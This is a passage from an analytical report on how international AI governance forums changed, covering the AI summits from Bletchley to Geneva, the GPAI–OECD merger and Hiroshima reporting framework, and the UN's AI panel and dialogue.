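The shift to measurement can be defended as a better focus, because members dropped aims they had hardly pursued together and kept the work they were already doing. They then published their first guidance within eight months, which is more than the loose Seoul statement had required. A technical group may also achieve more by avoiding arguments about regulation that its members have no power to settle.

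But the members' choice of work fits a search for common ground better than an attempt to concentrate on what they do best. They chose work that every member could accept and that an evaluator with little money could use. If they had wanted to build on their strengths, they would probably have continued the joint tests and begun with red-teaming or agents, where the British institute has particular expertise.

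The new name looks more like a retreat in the network's aims than a change in its methods. The sequence of events supports control by principals as the explanation, since the British and American governments changed their own institutes before the network changed its name. Depoliticisation is also plausible, and drafts or minutes from the San Diego meeting could show whether members disagreed about risk there. The planned guidance on agents will be another test, particularly if it explains what a government should conclude from a bad result.

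## The AI summits: from frontier risks to a general agenda

The AI summits took on more subjects over time, even as the institutes and network they had launched dropped some. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to agree on "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" (the most capable models of the day), according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the agenda ranged from retraining workers to saving energy, and the declaration did not contain the word "risk". Safety received less attention because each host chose its own subjects and nobody was responsible for finishing the previous summit's work.

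### Four declarations

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cyber-attacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight | False information, unequal access, energy use | Security of AI systems, energy use |
| Main commitments | Shared understanding of frontier risks, national policies based on risk | Work on thresholds for severe risks | Wider access, AI in the public interest, sustainable AI | Voluntary platforms and principles in seven areas |
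| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 61 signatories | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Follow-up | Another meeting in 2024 | Discussion of thresholds at the French summit | Other conferences on AI | "Continued cooperation", with no date |

At the first summit, governments agreed on a text broader than the meeting's purpose, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It covers jobs, health, bias and privacy before frontier risks, and the needs of developing countries after them, but it sets an agenda for further work only on frontier risks. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes Bletchley as focused on existential risk, a term the declaration does not use. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic,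 harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Because it also covers development and public services, later hosts could move to those subjects without contradicting it.

In Seoul, leaders put innovation and inclusion beside safety in the title of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). But the ministerial statement issued the next day was the most specific of the summit texts about danger. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to discuss them at the next summit. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the 27 countries listed in the "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending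 the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gives the number of signatories to the Seoul declaration and to the ministerial statement.

The Paris statement, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, set no thresholds. It credited the earlier summits with progress on safety and noted the promises companies had made there, then addressed access, jobs and energy. Like the earlier declarations, it covered only civilian AI.

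The New Delhi text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), goes further. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley Declaration mentions risk 18 times. Word counts are a crude measure, and one of New Delhi's seven sections covers "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". But that section names no specific danger. It supports security in AI systems, voluntary industry-led measures, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared online collection of tools and benchmarks.

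Sources differ slightly on how many governments and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text. The embassy lists 89, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, possibly because some joined late. Each count is about three times the number that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

### How a host sets the agenda

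A summit host chooses the theme, draws up the guest list and usually writes the first draft of the declaration. Other governments can ask for changes or refuse to sign, but they respond to the host's plan. The shift from frontier risks to a general agenda is visible in the summits' names. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, South Korea an AI Seoul Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

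Switzerland, the next host, shows how a host government sets the agenda. In New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said that his government had "not yet decided about the focus" and would develop it with other countries and groups. Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, also promised to build on the four earlier summits. Six months later the Swiss cabinet settled the theme and priorities at one of its own meetings. The Swiss may well have listened to other governments, but none of them had a vote. The cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out the priorities, and put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda.

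The summit series has no founding treaty and no secretariat, the permanent office that keeps an international organisation running between meetings. A treaty would let members object if a host left out a required subject. A secretariat would keep track of unfinished tasks. If three of its officials had spent the months after Seoul drafting thresholds, France would have had to decide what to do with the draft. Without a secretariat, the task could lapse without anyone deciding to drop it.

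Overlapping hosts gave the series a little continuity. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where frontier risks kept a prominent place. India co-hosted the Paris summit, as eWeek reported, and then held the next one in New Delhi. Frontier risks therefore lasted as a subject only while Britain, which had introduced them, helped run the meetings. The gaps between summits have also grown, from about six months for the first two to 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva, so it now takes longer before a summit can return to a neglected subject.

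This is an unusual form of control by principals, because the government in charge changes with every meeting. It also shows that a forum's agenda can widen without bureaucratic expansion, since the summits had no permanent staff to seek new tasks or larger budgets.

### The refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Three days after the summit ended, Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

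The US government did not explain its refusal in detail, but Vice President JD Vance set out its general position in a speech at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain objected that the statement did too little about one kind of risk, while Vance opposed the concern with risk itself, so a redraft that satisfied one government might have been less acceptable to the other.

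The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The American endorsement is easy to explain because the text supports voluntary measures and "respecting national sovereignty". Britain's is harder to reconcile with its stated reason for refusing in Paris, since the New Delhi text is no clearer about governance and hardly discusses national security. Either the British government had lowered its demands, or the objection it published in 2025 was not its only reason for refusing.

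### The companies' promises from Seoul

The most precise promises in the series came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or release any model it could not keep below it. Each also promised to publish these rules in a safety framework before the Paris summit.

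METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models and tracks these frameworks, counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All 12 had signed the commitments, so 60% of the signatories had kept their promise to publish. Mistral, Zhipu AI and Samsung were among the signatories missing from METR's list. The gap is less serious than it looks because some of the missing companies were not building the most powerful models, although they had signed knowing what the commitments required.

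Publication is also the easiest of the promises to check. A company can publish a framework with a threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. To find out whether the company would stop development, outsiders would need to see its test results and internal decisions. The commitments gave nobody the power to demand these, and the Paris statement only noted that the commitments existed. The problem is still open. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* reports that organisers of a workshop on the 2027 summit asked every regional group what would hold governments and companies to their promises.

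In New Delhi, companies made new commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These did not cancel the Seoul commitments, but a company could now take part in a summit's main voluntary scheme without reporting on dangerous capabilities.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British hosts of the Bletchley summit commissioned a report on the state of scientific knowledge about advanced AI and its risks, and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The report kept to its subject and its schedule. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition just before Paris, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, whose declaration does not mention the report.

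Unlike the summits, the International AI Safety Report has a permanent chair, a written task and a secretariat, which sits in Britain's institute. About 30 countries, together with the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), named experts to its advisory panel. A new summit host inherits the report and can ignore it, but cannot easily change its subject. Its dependence on Britain is a weakness, because a British minister could end the institute's support.

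The International AI Safety Report does not make policy recommendations. It assesses what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well existing safeguards work, and leaves governments to decide how to respond. This makes wide participation possible. The United States and China might both accept a finding that models are getting better at hacking, but neither would readily let an international panel tell it whether to license them. Recommendations that needed the consent of 30 governments would also require negotiation, and a government that disliked a proposal might try to weaken the evidence for it.

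The report therefore cannot fill the gap the Seoul ministers left. It can describe how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, but it cannot set the level at which that help becomes unacceptable. Limiting the report to expert knowledge is a form of depoliticisation, but the limit was there from the start, so it is not evidence of drift. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

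### Whether the wider agenda displaced safety

Most countries do not build frontier models and have little say over how companies test them. Their governments face more immediate questions about AI, such as whether it can help nurses in rural clinics, which languages it works in, and what happens to people whose jobs it takes over. A forum about the dangers of a few American and Chinese products gives these governments little to do. India therefore put affordable access and skills first when it hosted the summit. It was the first host in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Twelve African countries endorsed its declaration, compared with three at Bletchley.

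Safety is also an argument for widening the agenda, because a country needs skilled people and computing power to protect itself. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports his warning that models come from a few places but their risks can spread anywhere. On this view, training engineers in a poor country may prevent more harm there than another declaration about loss of control.

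Critics reply that the new subjects replaced frontier risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about the risks of rapid progress. The declarations largely support this criticism. The needs of lower-income countries justify the new subjects, but they don't explain why India dropped weapons and loss of control. A declaration has no fixed length, so India could have kept one paragraph on those risks and still added everything it wanted on skills and access.

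However, the omissions may have had little to do with India's priorities. After January 2025, the US government would probably have resisted any strong text on safety, whoever the host was. The United States, which has the most advanced developers, might have stayed away from a summit devoted entirely to frontier risks. The wider agenda at least kept the United States and China in the same forum.

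Some of the safety work had also moved to a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU met leading companies at Bletchley to discuss testing, without China or India. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and the statement of intent that led to the network of institutes. Because the network was now responsible for testing, later hosts had less reason to put it on the agenda. But the network then limited itself to methods of measurement. By 2026 the summits had dropped the work of setting thresholds for how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should hold it back, and the network had not taken it up.

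### Safety outside the series and the next summits

In November 2026 safety returned to the diplomatic agenda, mostly outside the summit series. Emmanuel Macron, who had hosted the Paris summit with its wider agenda less than two years earlier, did much to bring this about. On 9 November he convened about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and online. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said they had agreed on three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and greater responsibility for developers.

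The meeting led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which 17 states and ten developers had endorsed by later that month. The developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call had no means of enforcement. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, although they did set a deadline. A separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models had gained the support of 32 states and the European Commission. On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

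Macron's two meetings suggest that a host's choice depends on the moment as well as the country. They also show a drawback of the series. Governments that became worried about frontier models in autumn 2026 would have had to wait until the following summer for the next regular summit, so they organised their own meetings. These could be smaller and more focused, but they started again with new signatories and promises.

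The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The second priority brings back the word "safe" but applies it to how people use AI, whereas the Bletchley summit focused mainly on what developers build. The Swiss have left the framework open to new developments, so the events of autumn 2026 could still put frontier risks on the programme.

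Switzerland also wants to create "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports. That could address the lack of follow-up, but the cabinet's August announcement contained no plan for a secretariat. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Unless the Geneva summit creates a lasting arrangement, the Emirati government will be as free to choose a new agenda as earlier hosts were.

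## The G7 and the OECD: from a broad AI partnership to company reporting

Unlike the AI summits, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had a permanent secretariat. Fifteen members launched it in 2020, but they disagreed about its purpose and never gave it a reliable budget. In 2024 they merged it with the AI work of the OECD, a forum of mostly rich countries. By then the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had asked the OECD to monitor a new code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD responded by inviting companies to report on themselves. It does not check the reports for accuracy, and it had published 60 of them by 19 November 2026.

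### How the Global Partnership on AI worked

Canada originally wanted an International Panel on AI similar to the UN's climate panel, which assesses research for governments. Every G7 member except the United States supported the idea at the 2019 summit in Biarritz, according to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the Brookings think tank. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

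GPAI had four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Research centres in Montreal and Paris organised their experts, and a secretariat at the OECD served the member governments. In December 2023 members approved a third centre, in Tokyo, to support research in line with the G7's new principles for AI (ITU Association of Japan, *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*, 2025).

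This structure left Canada and France in charge of nearly all the substantive work, and other members felt they had little say. It also made GPAI hard to fund, because a government can pay dues to an international organisation but can hardly send money to another government's research centre. GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and the uncertain funding led to frequent staff changes.

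Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024 a member's annual contribution to GPAI's secretariat was €54,000, so the secretariat would have received less than €1.6 million even if all 29 member countries had paid. GPAI's centres had separate national funding.

The members disagreed most sharply about GPAI's mission. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI would supply practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network produced a definition of AI, a system for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. Experts who wanted their work to have an effect increasingly went to that network.

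GPAI's founders never settled whether it should be an advisory panel or a body that builds tools, so it had no agreed mandate to drift from. The governments that wanted it to build tools had more power than the experts who wanted an advisory panel.

### What the merger kept and ended

The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new one failed, and members extended the old one by six months. A group of 18 members then offered two options, which were to move the secretariat out of the OECD or to merge with it. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024. Its terms, in GPAI (2024), changed who controlled the work:

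| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 countries | 44 countries, including every OECD member |
| Who organises the work | Mainly the Montreal and Paris centres | The OECD secretariat |
| Who approves publications | GPAI's own governing bodies | All members, by consensus |
| Role of the three centres | Running the expert groups | Proposing projects and advising, without a vote |
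| Money for the secretariat | €54,000 per member | The OECD's core budget, plus €20,000 from each member that does not pay into it |

GPAI kept its name, its centres and its mix of countries. The merger terms give its six non-OECD members equal standing with the rest. Together, those six would contribute at most €120,000 a year, so GPAI now depends almost entirely on the OECD's budget. Brookings considered the merger a promising solution because this funding is more stable than voluntary contributions.

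The experts lost much of their independence. The OECD secretariat drafts an outline of each report, and a steering group and then all the members comment on it. The secretariat then writes the full text, which the members must approve by consensus, so one government can block publication. Experts can still pursue other projects under a related brand, but they must give members three weeks to comment, and the partnership's budget does not fund these projects.

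The merger also left it unclear whether some of GPAI's subjects would still be covered. The OECD's network had six expert groups, covering data and privacy, an AI index, risk and accountability, AI futures, incidents, and computing and climate. None was specifically about work or innovation, two of GPAI's original subjects. Under the merger terms, the secretariat would look for gaps and duplication among the groups. According to OECD records, the projects ministers have chosen since then include a catalogue of tools, wider use of the G7's reporting system, and databases on national policies, computing power and investment.

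### From the Hiroshima code to a questionnaire

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit it hosted in May 2023. Early discussions covered intellectual property and foreign information manipulation as well as the governance of advanced AI. In December, ministers adopted a framework that included guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a code of conduct for developers (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The code lists 11 voluntary actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, labelling AI-made content and helping to develop technical standards.

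In March 2024 G7 ministers promised to monitor how companies applied the code, and they turned to the OECD for a method. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from governments and outside experts. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried it that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened the system to everyone eligible in February 2025. It works as follows:

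1. An organisation checks that it is eligible. Its home country must belong to the OECD or GPAI, or have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.
2. It answers the questions online. The first version had 39, in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.
3. It confirms that it has internal approval to publish and accepts responsibility for the accuracy of its answers.
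4. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name.
5. OECD staff analyse the reports for common practices, and the organisation can update its report each year.

In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (OECD, 2026). Deployers are organisations that use someone else's AI system. The new version is also meant to be easier for small businesses to use.

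### Who reports, and what nobody checks

The OECD's register shows how participation changed after the first year:

| Reports from | 2025 | 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for all the net growth. It held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which suggests that a host government can recruit companies if it tries. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new version, but only about 20 had done so by 19 November. Mistral was among those that had not.

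OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, while Meta and xAI reported in neither. The other participants include Japanese telephone companies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. This variety makes the reports hard to compare, because a school and a company training frontier models face very different risks.

Bogen and colleagues analysed the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60. Anthropic's was 10 pages. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. As a result, companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate existing practices from plans.

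Frontier developers had the most to disclose but sometimes gave the least detail. Several linked to their own policies and technical documents instead of answering directly. Linking avoids repetition, but companies can later change the linked pages, which makes it harder to see how their practices have developed.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, which published this analysis, and one of the ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The analysis criticises large companies, which makes a bias in their favour less likely. Some of its other findings come from a survey, which is weaker evidence because the researchers recruited the 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels.

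The reports do contain some information about severe risks. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the first 20 reports, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Ministers in Seoul had wanted to discuss such thresholds together. Each company describes its own approach in the questionnaire, and no government has to decide whether a company's threshold is too high.

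The OECD says that it does not review, screen or verify reports before publishing them, and that its logo does not certify compliance with the code. If a company reported that it tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but skipped the test before its latest release, the reporting system would not reveal this. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who did the audit and what they found. Readers would then at least know which claims rest on the company's word alone.

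Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that a company that admitted a weakness could score below one that hid it. This is a good objection to ranking unverified reports, but it is weaker if auditors check the answers. Without some way to compare the reports, a careful company gains little from reporting, and careless companies can appear beside it in the register.

### Whether reporting is all that remains

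Alongside the reporting system, Japan still runs a Friends Group of governments that support the Hiroshima Process's principles. It had 57 member countries by January 2026. In March the group adopted an action plan at a meeting in Tokyo, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by CAIDP, a civil society organisation in the group's partner network. But 13 of the 57 countries did not clearly meet the reporting system's eligibility rules, so a developer in Kenya or the United Arab Emirates could be unable to report on the code even though its government supports it.

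Reporting is better seen as the point at which the process first reached companies. The questions follow all 11 actions in the code, so the process has not dropped any of the code's subjects. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Having to describe a procedure for handling AI incidents could also prompt a company without a clear one to create it.

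The G7 had asked for a way to monitor the code, but unverified self-reporting is a weak form of monitoring. The aims have also shifted. The code is for organisations that develop advanced AI, but version 2.0 of the reporting framework is designed to reach many businesses that only use it. In a press release from OECD (2026), the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that openness about safety practices would "contribute to the adoption of AI across industries". More users of AI may now explain their precautions, but governments will learn little from this about the models that worried them in 2023.

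### What leads the G7 and G20 agendas

The G7's own agenda has moved towards the economy. At the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, leaders issued a statement on "AI for prosperity", calling for more innovation and wider adoption of secure and trustworthy AI, and promoting the use of AI in public services (G7, 2025).

A year later in Evian, leaders again discussed frontier models at length, mainly their economic effects and who could use them. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Euronews (2026) reports that Washington's recent decision to block foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models weighed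 on the talks. The dispute over Britain's access still occurred three months later.

G7 leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Evian. According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), this was only the second formal session between G7 leaders and business figures at a G7 summit. The leaders also issued a declaration on children's safety online, which covered chatbots and AI-made images of sexual abuse. So the G7 still addresses AI risks, but it has divided them among finance, cybersecurity and child protection.

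In the G20, which includes China, India and other large developing economies, the change was sharper. The leaders' declaration in South Africa in November 2025 linked safe AI to human rights, fairness, privacy and human oversight (Digital Policy Alert, *G20 leaders adopted declaration in South Africa summit*). The following September, under the American presidency, the G20 published "AI Prosperity Objectives" (G20, 2026), which open with productivity, competitiveness and the revival of industry. They mention risk as something for each sector to consider when it deploys AI. The comparison is imperfect because objectives on prosperity naturally start with the economy, whereas a leaders' declaration covers many subjects.

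Britain will host the G20 in 2027. The UK government confirmed this in November 2025 in *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, which put growth, trade and investment first. AI safety may yet become more prominent, since Burnham has set the next G20 meeting as the deadline for his institute's standards work. The United States will chair the G7 in the same year (G7 Research Group, 2025), and its recent G20 objectives suggest that it will again emphasise growth.

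### Which explanations fit

Depoliticisation explains GPAI's limits well. As the theory predicts, governments first disagreed about whether experts should advise them on policy, and those that objected then gave the experts technical work instead. The evidence is weaker for the Hiroshima code. A questionnaire lets the EU and the United States cooperate without agreeing on what level of risk is acceptable, but there is no public evidence that G7 members considered a stronger system and rejected it to avoid a dispute.

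The OECD's working methods explain the form of the monitoring system. Its staff collect information, compare it and write reports for members to approve. When the G7 asked for a monitoring system, they built a questionnaire, a public register and a regular analysis. This fits Barnett and Finnemore's argument that organisations adapt new missions to the rules they already know. The OECD had no power to inspect companies, and self-reporting was one of the few methods open to it, so its choice does not amount to goal displacement. The case for goal displacement would be stronger if staff began to treat a growing number of reports as proof that AI had become safer.

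Resource dependence helps to explain why the system is so undemanding, since the OECD relies on companies to volunteer. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to design the questionnaire completed it in the first year. If OECD staff added audits or rankings, more companies might drop out unless governments gave them a reason to stay, for example by considering the reports when buying AI systems.

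Member governments made the decisions that changed both bodies, which supports control by principals as an explanation. GPAI's members chose the merger, the G7 requested the monitoring, and each presidency has promoted its own priorities. The OECD gained work and influence, but bureaucratic expansion is a weaker explanation because GPAI's members could have left the OECD altogether and instead chose closer integration with it.

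## The United Nations: what was proposed for AI and what was created

The United Nations has two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments, and both started work in 2026. They do less than the UN's advisers had proposed, but neither has lost a function since it began. Member states set the limits in advance, removing several functions and adding some subjects during eight months of negotiation in 2025.

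### What the advisers proposed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, who served as individuals, and it held more than 50 consultation sessions, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. It published an interim report that December and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The final report represents a majority consensus, so individual members may disagree with parts of it.

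Across the two reports, the advisers discussed these functions:

- scientific assessment of AI by an international panel
- a regular policy dialogue
- an exchange for AI standards
- capacity building, which means helping countries to gain the skills and computing power to use and govern AI
- a fund
- monitoring and enforcement, as a possible later step

The advisers modelled the panel on bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that they wanted the dialogue to draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI.

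A panel needs scientists and a small staff, and a fund needs donors. Monitoring would require governments to let outsiders examine their companies, and enforcement would require them to accept penalties. The panel and the dialogue probably came first because they require less of governments.

### From the Compact to the resolution

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, agreeing to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. The Advisory Body had released its final report three days earlier, too late to have much effect on the text. The Compact's first draft that April already included the panel and an annual dialogue, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*.

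The Compact left the details to the General Assembly, where Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. The talks began with the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarised what states had asked for in the first consultations. The Group of 77 and China (G77), the largest negotiating bloc, speaks for developing countries. It set out its aims that February in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

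| Function | Who or what proposed it | Resolution of August 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Advisory Body, Compact | Annual report by 40 experts | Survived |
| Policy dialogue | Advisory Body, Compact | Up to two days a year | Survived |
| Capacity building | Advisory Body, G77 | A topic for the dialogue, with practical help left to other UN bodies | Survived in part |
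| Standards exchange | Advisory Body | Talks on making approaches to governance compatible | Reduced to a topic |
| Agreed text on AI governance | Drafts of May to July 2025 | Consultations on "common understandings" in 2027 | Postponed and weakened |
| New research | G77, elements paper | Existing research only | Vanished |
| Horizon scanning and early warnings | Elements paper | No mention | Vanished |
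| Fund | Advisory Body | Voluntary gifts to support the panel and dialogue | Left out |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Advisory Body, as a later possibility | No mention | Left out |

The Assembly could still create a fund by a separate decision, since this resolution only sets the terms for two bodies. The panel may publish short thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It could use one to warn governments about a new danger, but it has no duty to do so.

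The list of topics for the dialogue grew during the talks. The draft agenda in early June had six, one of which read only "capacity gaps". Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported that the G77 could not support that draft. Three weeks later, the next draft expanded "capacity gaps" into a paragraph on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills in developing countries, and added a seventh topic, open-source software and open AI models.

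### Who asked for the limits

The drafts show when each limit appeared, but seldom which government wanted it. The restriction to existing research has the clearest history. In February, the G77 asked that the panel be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly about developing countries. The elements paper included part of this request. In its response to the first full draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents businesses, asked for a clear statement that the panel "does not conduct new research". By mid-May the draft referred only to "existing research". This suggests the business view prevailed, although governments may have reached the same view independently.

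The May draft had asked the panel for a "policy-relevant" annual report. In early June, the UN's second revised draft (2025) changed this to "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore tell governments that a safeguard often fails, but not that they should make it compulsory. No public statement from the talks identifies who requested the change. The G77 had wanted policy recommendations to come from the dialogue, so barring the panel from making them did not directly contradict its position.

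Negotiators tightened the restriction to non-military AI in stages. The early June draft only described the Compact as covering the non-military domain. The UN's third revised draft (2025) applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the July draft extended it to everything the panel and dialogue do. No draft or published statement identifies the state behind the restriction, and negotiators may have carried it over from the Compact. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, warned that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in computer networks could help a hospital protect itself or an army attack one. The panel can study the model as a civilian product but has no remit to assess the army's use of it.

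The June draft also limited funding. The first draft had asked Guterres to set up a secretariat with help from three named UN bodies, but the June draft dropped the names and asked for support "within existing resources". Any further funding depends on voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors. The G77 had asked for transparent funding, and the resolution requires the UN to make these contributions public. It does not bar AI companies from helping to fund a panel that assesses their products.

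The rules for choosing members and the text expected from the dialogue changed in almost every draft:

| Draft, 2025 | How the panel is chosen | Text expected from the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| First, March | Guterres appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Second, May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members; states elect half the committee | A declaration adopted by the Assembly |
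| Third, early June | Guterres proposes 40 names; the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Fourth, late June | As before, with at most two members per nationality | An Assembly resolution |
| Fifth, July | As before, but with at most two per affiliation instead | A declaration negotiated by states |
| Final, August | At most two per nationality or affiliation, with "due consideration" for states' nominees | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

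The G77 wanted governments to have more control over the selection of panel members. In March, it "strongly" rejected a selection committee and asked for a structure like that of the UN's climate panel, with government representatives in a plenary and an elected bureau. The May draft instead gave states half the seats on an appointment committee and created a twice-yearly Plenary on AI, where they could comment on the panel's work. Both provisions were gone by June, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The June drafts referred to states' nominees, the July draft left this reference out, and the final text restored it. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77 listed a meaningful role in nominations among its core priorities.

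The G77 also wanted the dialogue to have a clear outcome. The May, late June and July drafts would each have produced a formal text on AI governance. The International Chamber of Commerce opposed this because it wanted the dialogue to share good practice and avoid "negotiations over wording of text". Global Partners Digital opposed outcomes that only states would negotiate. The final resolution asked the co-chairs of the 2027 dialogue to hold consultations between governments. This is weaker than the July draft but stronger than the March draft, which asked only for a summary.

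### The American objection

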